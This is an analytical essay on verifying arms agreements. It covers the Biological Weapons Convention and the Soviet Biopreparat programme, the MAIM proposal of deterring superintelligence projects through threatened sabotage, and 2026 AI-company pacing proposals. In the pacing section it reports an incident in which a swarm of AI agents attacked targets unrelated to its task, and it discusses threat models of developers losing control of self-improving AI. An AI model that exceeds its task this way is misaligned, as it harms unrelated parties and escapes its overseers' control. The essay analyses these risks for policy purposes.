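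A complete ban is harder to judge, because some explosions will always be too small to detect. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" for this reason. But requiring absolute assurance would rule out every other arms treaty too. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, took a more practical approach in 1963. He accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat, compared that risk with the risk of leaving every country free to test, and concluded that the United States would be safer with the treaty.

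## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all weapons that spread germs or toxins to cause disease, but it provides for no routine inspections. The governments that drafted it knew they could not check compliance, whereas in 1963 the nuclear powers had banned only the tests they could detect. The United States accepted a ban it could not check because it had already given up its biological weapons and thought a country that cheated would gain little from them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

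### Why Washington accepted a ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, without waiting for a treaty or any promise from the Soviet Union. The United States would keep only defensive research, such as work on immunisation. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons produced by living organisms, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile. The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology.

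Biological weapons had doubtful military value. Germs take days to disable anyone and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, a 1971 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger wrote that biological weapons had "questionable utility" and that inspections could work only if they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". All the agencies involved therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". But the lack of a better option did not make the procedure adequate. It would be adequate only if a country gained little by cheating, so the American position depended on the estimate that the weapons had little military value.

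Washington wanted stricter verification for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Armies had used chemical weapons, and many states kept stocks to deter others from using them again. According to a State Department history of the biological convention, American negotiators argued that such states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were disarming too. A mid-1970s memorandum, which the State Department later published, stated the principle that how much verification a treaty needs should depend on how useful the weapons are and how much a violation would endanger the country. The memorandum called the measures in the biological convention "minimal" and favored more specific ones for chemical weapons. The 1993 chemical treaty lets inspectors go to a suspect site at 12 hours' notice, and the state concerned cannot refuse.

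The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons in one treaty. It dropped this demand on 30 March 1971. In *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, Guhin told Kissinger the same day that the Soviets apparently expected the United States to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol soon. The Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. By August the two countries had submitted identical drafts. Kissinger saw an obvious advantage in the deal because it would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

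The convention's controls consist of two articles. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, supplying "all possible evidence", and the Council may investigate. The convention gives the accuser no way to collect that evidence. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could also veto any investigation of itself.

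### Why germs are hard to inspect

Article I of the convention prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention has no list of forbidden germs, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Vaccine developers need live pathogens, which they grow in fermenters, use to infect animals and may study to see how they travel through the air. A weapons laboratory does all of this too. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009) concludes that this overlap makes verification "difficult, if not impossible".

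The problem is worse because biological weapons programmes can be small. A state can develop a biological weapon in a few rooms of an ordinary research institute, whereas a missile needs a silo or launcher that satellites can photograph. The state also doesn't need to keep a large stock, because it can grow one from a small sample. Inspectors would have to read laboratory notes, test strains and question staff to tell defensive work from offensive work, and in doing so they would learn a drug company's trade secrets and the gaps in a country's defences. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating requires unusually extensive access, but a state can safely grant unusually little.

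Even defensive work can look like a violation. To find out whether a vaccine will stop a new weapon, researchers may want to make the weapon. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* (2020) notes that critics have repeatedly accused the United States of doing defensive research that was on the edge of legality and left offensive options open. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that secret research of this kind could start an arms race, because rivals will prepare for what they suspect.

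A determined state can frustrate even inspectors with sweeping powers. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to accept UN inspections far more intrusive than any treaty would impose, but it obstructed and delayed them and did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union began expanding its programme at about the time it signed the convention. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, officially a state agency for making medicines. Alibek, the agency's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, says in his memoir *Biohazard* that its main function was to develop and produce weapons. The network had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part.

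Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people and produced and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Federation of American Scientists gives a lower estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people in the wider network, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. It also reports that about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and half on cures or antidotes. The cover was therefore partly true, and a visitor could have watched thousands of people doing legitimate medical research.

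Moscow had reasons to want these weapons that the American estimate of 1971 left out. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) explains that Soviet scientists used molecular genetics to make germs resistant to antibiotics. They also tried to alter the surfaces of germs so that vaccines would fail and detectors would miss them. These techniques were only just emerging when negotiators finished the convention. An estimate of the weapons' value that was reasonable in 1971 could soon be out of date, and the treaty did not provide for inspections as a safeguard if that happened.

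Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. Nobody had inspected the American programme as it closed down, and in the late 1960s the United States had run a deception campaign falsely implying that it had a secret programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet suspicion. That suspicion hardly explains the scale of the Soviet programme. But the lack of verification also hurt the United States, which had disarmed but could not prove it.

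In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. According to investigations summarised in Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a nearby military laboratory had accidentally released anthrax into the air. American officials suspected this, but anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, and foreign investigators could not visit the site.

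Western intelligence agencies therefore strongly suspected Soviet violations but had poor proof. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly and correctly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme in violation of the convention. But it also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, and independent scientists had already traced much of the supposed toxin there to bee droppings. This gave governments an easy reason to dismiss the whole booklet if they wanted to.

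Proof came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019) calls this the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating a post-war arms control treaty.

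The first defector took 16 years to appear. Even if the workforce averaged only 25,000, half of Wasil and colleagues' figure, that is one disclosure in 400,000 person-years of work. This is partly because many employees knew only their own part of the programme. An AI treaty that relies on whistleblowers to reveal a covert project would need them to come forward much sooner.

The public record of the Soviet programme is still incomplete. Zilinskas wrote in 2005 that the insiders' accounts covered only the nominally civilian side, and that the larger and more important military side was unknown to outsiders. In their later history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia still had parts of an offensive programme.

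### Whom the ban restrained

The deterrence condition, p > G/(G + C), where p is the chance of exposure, G the gain from cheating unnoticed and C the penalty, clearly separates the United States from the Soviet Union. Kissinger's memorandum implies that G was close to zero for the United States. If G was 0.1 and C was 5, a 2 percent chance of exposure would have been enough to deter cheating, and a free press and a suspicious Congress could have provided that without inspectors. If the weapons were a net burden, G was negative and the United States would have complied even with no chance of exposure.

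For Moscow, G was much larger and C was small. If they were 10 and 1, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 91 percent, which no inspectorate of the period could have reached. The response to Pasechnik's defection supports the low value of C. Britain and the United States then had the proof they had lacked, but they raised the matter with Moscow privately to avoid damaging relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Exposure at a more hostile moment might have hurt the Soviet Union more, though it could still have vetoed a UN investigation.

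Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect Biopreparat to the lack of robust verification and the reliance on self-reporting. They are probably right about detection, but inspections would have deterred Moscow from running the programme only if other governments had also been ready to punish a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks, and Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

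The convention's successes are harder to attribute. Before it existed, Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom had announced that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, and the United States had renounced them. The treaty added a permanent legal commitment, which a later government would have had to break or publicly renounce to rearm. Membership has since grown to 189 states, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), which describes the norm against using biological weapons as almost universally accepted. No government now admits to having or seeking them.

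CISSM reports that between the ban and the end of the 1980s, half a dozen or more countries decided to develop biological weapons. The norm did not stop governments that saw a military use for the weapons, though it did force them to hide their programmes. The treaty was still defensible for the United States, which gave up nothing it wanted to keep. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons for decades and would probably have continued without a treaty. The US mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union also placed little value on them.

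### The protocol of 2001 and the talks since

After the Cold War, governments tried to add verification to the convention. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts whether it was technically possible. The experts reported in 1993, and a 1994 conference set up a new group to draft a legally binding instrument. By 2001 that group had a draft protocol that followed the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit some routinely and others when a party raised a suspicion.

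The United States rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American statement that the protocol would "do little to deter those countries seeking to develop biological weapons" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also feared that the protocol would give a false impression that an international body could verify compliance. Some developing countries disliked the draft because they thought its export controls discriminated against them.

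Inspections of biological work can be both too weak and too intrusive, and Kissinger had made much the same two complaints in 1971. Mahley was surely right that a small team in an undeclared building could escape notice. A programme the size of Biopreparat would have been harder to hide. If inspectors had been able to visit its declared pharmaceutical plants, it would have had to keep weapons work out of them or risk discovery, and it would have lost much of the cover that made such a large programme possible. The protocol could have made large violations harder while doing little about small ones. By rejecting it, the United States protected its secrets but left the chance of detecting either kind of violation about the same.

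Verification then stayed off the agenda for two decades. States are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) finds that few do and that the form is outdated. The same article puts the convention's annual budget at $1.5 million and its permanent staff at three. No state used the Article VI complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine and failed to get the Security Council to investigate.

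In December 2022 the parties agreed to discuss verification again and created a working group. They did not agree on what verification should look like, and *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023) found little consensus even on its purpose. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had settled most of a draft report, including plans for new bodies on scientific advice and international cooperation. They still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials, with some states wanting easier access for peaceful uses and others wanting to keep the right to refuse transfers (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

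The group's final five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes an Italian ambassador's warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspections any time soon, because the nearly finished text on verification only sets out which topics later discussions might cover.

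## Threatening sabotage instead of agreeing on inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way of restraining AI that, unlike both treaties, could start without promises between governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argue that a state will hold back from seeking dominance through AI if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

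Under MAIM, each state watches the others by national technical means, decides for itself whether a project has become dangerous, and acts if it thinks so. No inspector has to confirm that a rival is complying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that the minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty and that more stable forms would include agreed verification. The minimal form therefore depends on what a state can find out without its rival's help.

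### Premises and escalation

The argument starts from the premise that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. The rival could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. This could turn a short lead into an enormous one. The developer could also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies too.

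But such a project would be easy to disrupt. It would need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. The supply of those chips is fragile, and most laboratories guard their secrets badly. Rivals would therefore have a motive and the means to stop the project, and a state that understood this would not start one.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that a state could not depend on even a very advanced AI for a disarming strike, because nobody could rehearse the strike and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off the network. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to disarm them, they may attack even if Fearon is right.

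Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China threatens. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. The product is about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by Delaney's own definitions, the delay requires only the first two steps, so its chance is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that Washington also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a fairly sympathetic reader expects MAIM to fail more often than not.

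The steps of escalation are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to announce roughly which activities would provoke the more severe steps. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to stop and shows that the attacker is serious.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under MAD, a state attacks only in retaliation, and its enemy holds back because it cannot destroy the weapons the state would retaliate with. Under MAIM, a state attacks a project before it is complete. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore objects that MAIM inverts MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's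 nuclear programme. They reject the charge that the threat is unilateral and coercive, saying that those words better describe the bid for dominance. The words can fit both. MAIM is meant to stop anyone from using a lead to decide the outcome alone, but a state that carries out the threat also acts without anyone's consent.

### What a state can see without permission

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five methods that need little or no access from the state under suspicion. They wrote with treaties in mind, but a state preparing to sabotage a project would have to use the same ones:

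| Method | What it can reveal | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | The site may be underground or look like something else |
| Energy monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Readings are coarse, and a site may have its own power supply |
| Customs data | Imports of advanced chips and other parts | The state may make its own chips or use older ones |
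| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | The real buyer may hide behind other companies |
| Whistleblowers | What people inside are working on | Few people may know, and the state may cut them off |

The first four methods are good at finding large buildings full of chips. Commercial satellite images can show objects less than a metre across, and infrared sensors can detect the heat the chips give off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections.

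Power readings illustrate both the uses and the limits of these methods. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, so the site has about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site performs about 2.5 × 10^24 a day. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations, which this site could complete in about four days. An analyst with the power reading would know that the site could have completed such a run, but not whether it did, because the same chips might have been used to answer customers' questions.

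Wasil and colleagues therefore conclude that national technical means have a limited ability to identify violations in software. This is a serious gap for MAIM, because its supporters most want to deter a change in what a known data centre is doing. Thousands of AI agents improving their own successors look much the same from orbit as thousands of agents working for paying customers. Better algorithms are equally hard to see. If researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, the same data centre can do ten times as much training without new chips, extra power or any visible change to the building.

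Intelligence agencies may already have missed one such advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, cites a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 was not a superintelligence, and DeepSeek published it, whereas a laboratory making a bid for dominance would keep its work secret.

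Of the five methods, only whistleblowers can directly reveal what is happening inside. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying them, and cite three people who shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Those three were reporting to a government that wanted the information, whereas an engineer on a government's own covert project would have to defect. The Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for well over a decade while the biological weapons treaty was in force before a senior scientist did so. That leaves spying, mostly by breaking into the laboratories' computers, so MAIM's claim that it can work without inspections depends heavily on how poor the laboratories' security is.

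### Red lines inside a data centre

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what will trigger it. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation without human help. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is roughly the last moment to react. It is also hard to tell when recursion has begun. A company can hand over research to its models a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. A rival can't solve this by watching for models built specially for AI research, because any model that is very good at programming will be useful for it. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

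The gradual approach to the line has already begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. As of late 2026, no government has treated this as grounds for a bombing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed precise limits. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. States could clarify their limits in continuing talks, and if talks failed, the other side would learn from a first small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

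This is a good answer to the complaint that the lines are vague, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can see them. If hackers shut down the power grid, the whole country knows at once, and the only uncertainty is how the government will respond. When a laboratory takes the last humans out of its research, a rival state may not notice, in which case being vague about how it would respond does not help.

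### False alarms

Analysts could miss a real bid for superintelligence, but they could also mistake a harmless project for one. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Washington then sabotages the project and China retaliates. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so the two sides may honestly disagree about who is ahead, and each could enter a war expecting to win.

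The size of the stakes makes mistaken attacks more likely. Let r be the probability that a suspicious project is a real bid for dominance. Let D be the loss to the watching state if a real bid succeeds, and W the expected cost of an attack, including retaliation. If an attack always works, the state does better by attacking when

r × D > W, or r > W/D.

Suppose D is 100 and W is 10. The state should then attack any project that it thinks has more than a 10 percent chance of being a real bid. Now suppose that 20 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and that the state's intelligence services flag 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. They will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so each alarm has a 27 percent chance of being correct. That is above the threshold, so the state attacks on every alarm, and nearly three in four of its targets are innocent. If only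 half of its attacks work, the threshold doubles to 20 percent, and the state still attacks on every alarm.

Starting with mild sabotage reduces the harm from each mistake. But reducing that harm, W, also lowers the threshold for acting, so a state that follows this reasoning will interfere more often and on weaker evidence. If false alarms are frequent, rival states also have less reason to hold back, because they expect to be attacked whatever they do.

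Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds warnings and intermediate steps. They are right that MAIM does not cause the poor visibility, and a frightened government might well attack without any doctrine. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage puts its reputation at stake if it does not act when a rival seems close to superintelligence, and it has probably spent years preparing the attack.

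### Hardened sites and fast progress

The threat also has to be strong enough. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker would also have to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so the threat of retaliation might deter the sabotage.

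Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. In the deterrence condition, p > G/(G + C), the penalty C measures how much worse off a caught violator is than a state that complied. If sabotage only cancels the attempt, C is close to zero, so the state has little to lose by trying, and the required chance of detection p is close to 100 percent. To raise C, the attacker has to threaten more than the project, which means escalating towards general war.

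Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop such a state. Protecting a project against attack takes money and time that would otherwise go into research. A state that builds fortified data centres while refusing to negotiate also reveals its intentions. Both points seem sound for now, but the result would be a slower race with better warning, which is less than the stable standoff that the name suggests.

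Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence will rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state that feared a rival's project would then have to choose between doing nothing and open war.

A fast recursion would make the choice harder. Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so there is little evidence for either estimate. The timing condition requires detection and response together to take less time than breakout. If detection takes three months, a breakout time of one year leaves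 the attacker nine months to warn, sabotage, wait for an answer and escalate, while a breakout time of four months leaves only one. Escalating step by step is safer than beginning with missiles because each step gives the other side time to reconsider, and fast progress removes that time. A state that expects a fast recursion would have to strike harder and earlier, on worse evidence.

### When to strike and when to stop

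According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone. Abecassis calls this circular because the threat depends on a line that the state cannot monitor without inspections, and the state can win inspections only if the threat already works. The state could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. But other states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and any information they hand over under duress needs careful checking.

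One way out is to draw the line at something visible from outside. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a state could threaten any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Abecassis would go further, drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The nuclear powers did something similar in 1963 when they banned the tests they could detect. The drawbacks are much greater for AI, because a limit on chips and data centres also holds back medicine, commerce and everything else that runs on them. But other states could at least use satellites and customs records to tell whether a state had crossed the line.

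The attacker also needs to know when to stop, and this part of the problem has had less attention. Suppose that sabotage works and the rival announces that it has closed its project. The rival may instead have moved its researchers and a saved copy of the model somewhere else. The attacker, which had one enormous site to watch before, may now have to look for several smaller ones. If it believes such announcements too easily, a hidden project can continue, but if it never believes them, the rival won't be any safer for complying. The threat therefore works only if the rival can prove that it has stopped.

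In the war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides went on developing AI at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen a game in which sabotage halted development altogether. The games are a small sample of people playing roles, but the result makes sense, because each side could do damage and neither could establish that the other had stopped development. Delaney argues that whether a MAIM regime could last for years "depends crucially on verification", because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first.

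A state can begin a sabotage campaign before verification exists, but it still needs verification to choose a target, judge the damage and end the campaign.

### Monitoring or secrecy

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards cooperation. They argue that states will not rush to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that this threat gives them one. They think rivals would come to prefer mutual visibility to a race that each regards as a national emergency. Even those who dislike MAIM can see some sense in this, since an honest state under threat gains a lot by proving its honesty.

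But Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, describes transparency as only one way to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can also protect and conceal the project, or threaten to retaliate. Coe and Vaynman's model of the harm from disclosure may help explain why a state might prefer the other two. That harm is about as great as it can be when the other side has announced that it is preparing to attack the site it wants to inspect. The threat therefore makes it more dangerous to admit inspectors as well as to refuse them.

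For MAIM to work, laboratories need security strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's work (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Delaney suggests that a government which prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. It is hard to imagine a company or an intelligence agency accepting this. Arnold points out that a rival that can read a laboratory's files to check its progress can also steal its models. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay replies that theft would narrow the gap between the rivals and so arguably counts as a form of MAIM. That may be true, but the risk of theft gives the leader another reason to tighten its security.

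Much of the American advice published since then favors protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with commitments to specific responses such as sanctions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States also disperse, conceal and harden its own. The promise would calm the rivalry, but the concealment would make any later agreement to limit AI harder to verify, because inspectors looking for a covert project have much the same difficulties as a military trying to bomb it.

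Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja chose as their comparison, accepted unusually thorough nuclear inspections in 2015, while under sanctions and at risk of attack, in exchange for sanctions relief. It suspended cooperation with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Many other things had changed in those ten years, but the contrast suggests that pressure is more likely to produce inspections when a state can expect something in return.

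Whether threats of sabotage lead a state to accept monitoring of its AI depends largely on whether it can still hide its work. The owner of a giant data centre visible to satellites gives away little by confirming its location, and may gain a lot by showing that the centre is serving customers. Threats could push such an owner to accept monitoring if it revealed little else. Inspections and devices attached to the hardware might meet that condition, but they need consent. A state that can spread its work over many small sites, or expects to be able to soon, is better off keeping it secret. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Mueller, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking one exposes the other. They suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different, for example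 through separate hardware, so that a state could show what a civilian system is for without revealing everything else.

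## Company proposals to slow development in 2026

The companies that run AI data centres know what is happening inside them, while a state planning to sabotage an AI project has to guess. In the second half of 2026, some of these companies offered to slow down and let outsiders check. People in the industry call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. A company can do some of this alone, but larger slowdowns depend on what its rivals do, and so on whether anyone can verify what they do.

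### What the companies proposed and did

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. They argued that the tools do not yet exist and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to press coverage listed by The AI Daily Brief.

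In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

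The essay sets out three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which for legal reasons would need government support. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions, but the other two need partners.

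OpenAI also acted alone that month by pausing the training and evaluation of its top models, a step its leaders later described as having "a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Outsiders had no say in when such pauses began or ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

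On 30 November both companies published new proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from liability.

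Anthropic took two of these steps before there was any law. It delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay, in which Anthropic says that it wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

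OpenAI's proposal that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, depended on others. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismissed the idea as a fancy way of having no limits at all. That is harsh, but The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essay names neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer.

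| Measure | Who would carry it out | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| September pause in training and evaluation | OpenAI | The company's own decision |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic | The company's own decision |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic | The company's own decision |
| 60- to 90-day wait | All leading US companies | A federal law |
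| Common limits on capability | Leading companies | Agreement on a measure and on safeguards |
| International pacing | Governments | Verification tools and rivals' consent |

A company can slow down alone only briefly because its lead is small. According to Amodei's essay, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company would probably keep its place after a six-week delay, but could not count on that after a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this makes unilateral restraint inadequate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*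 nonetheless suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

### How much time the delays buy

Lifland's group ran the Anthropic measures through its model of AI progress. The six-week delay in pretraining moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay itself. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting periods did better because they would apply to every new model:

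| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's estimates | Delay to superintelligence in Gould and Bostock's run |
|---|---|---|
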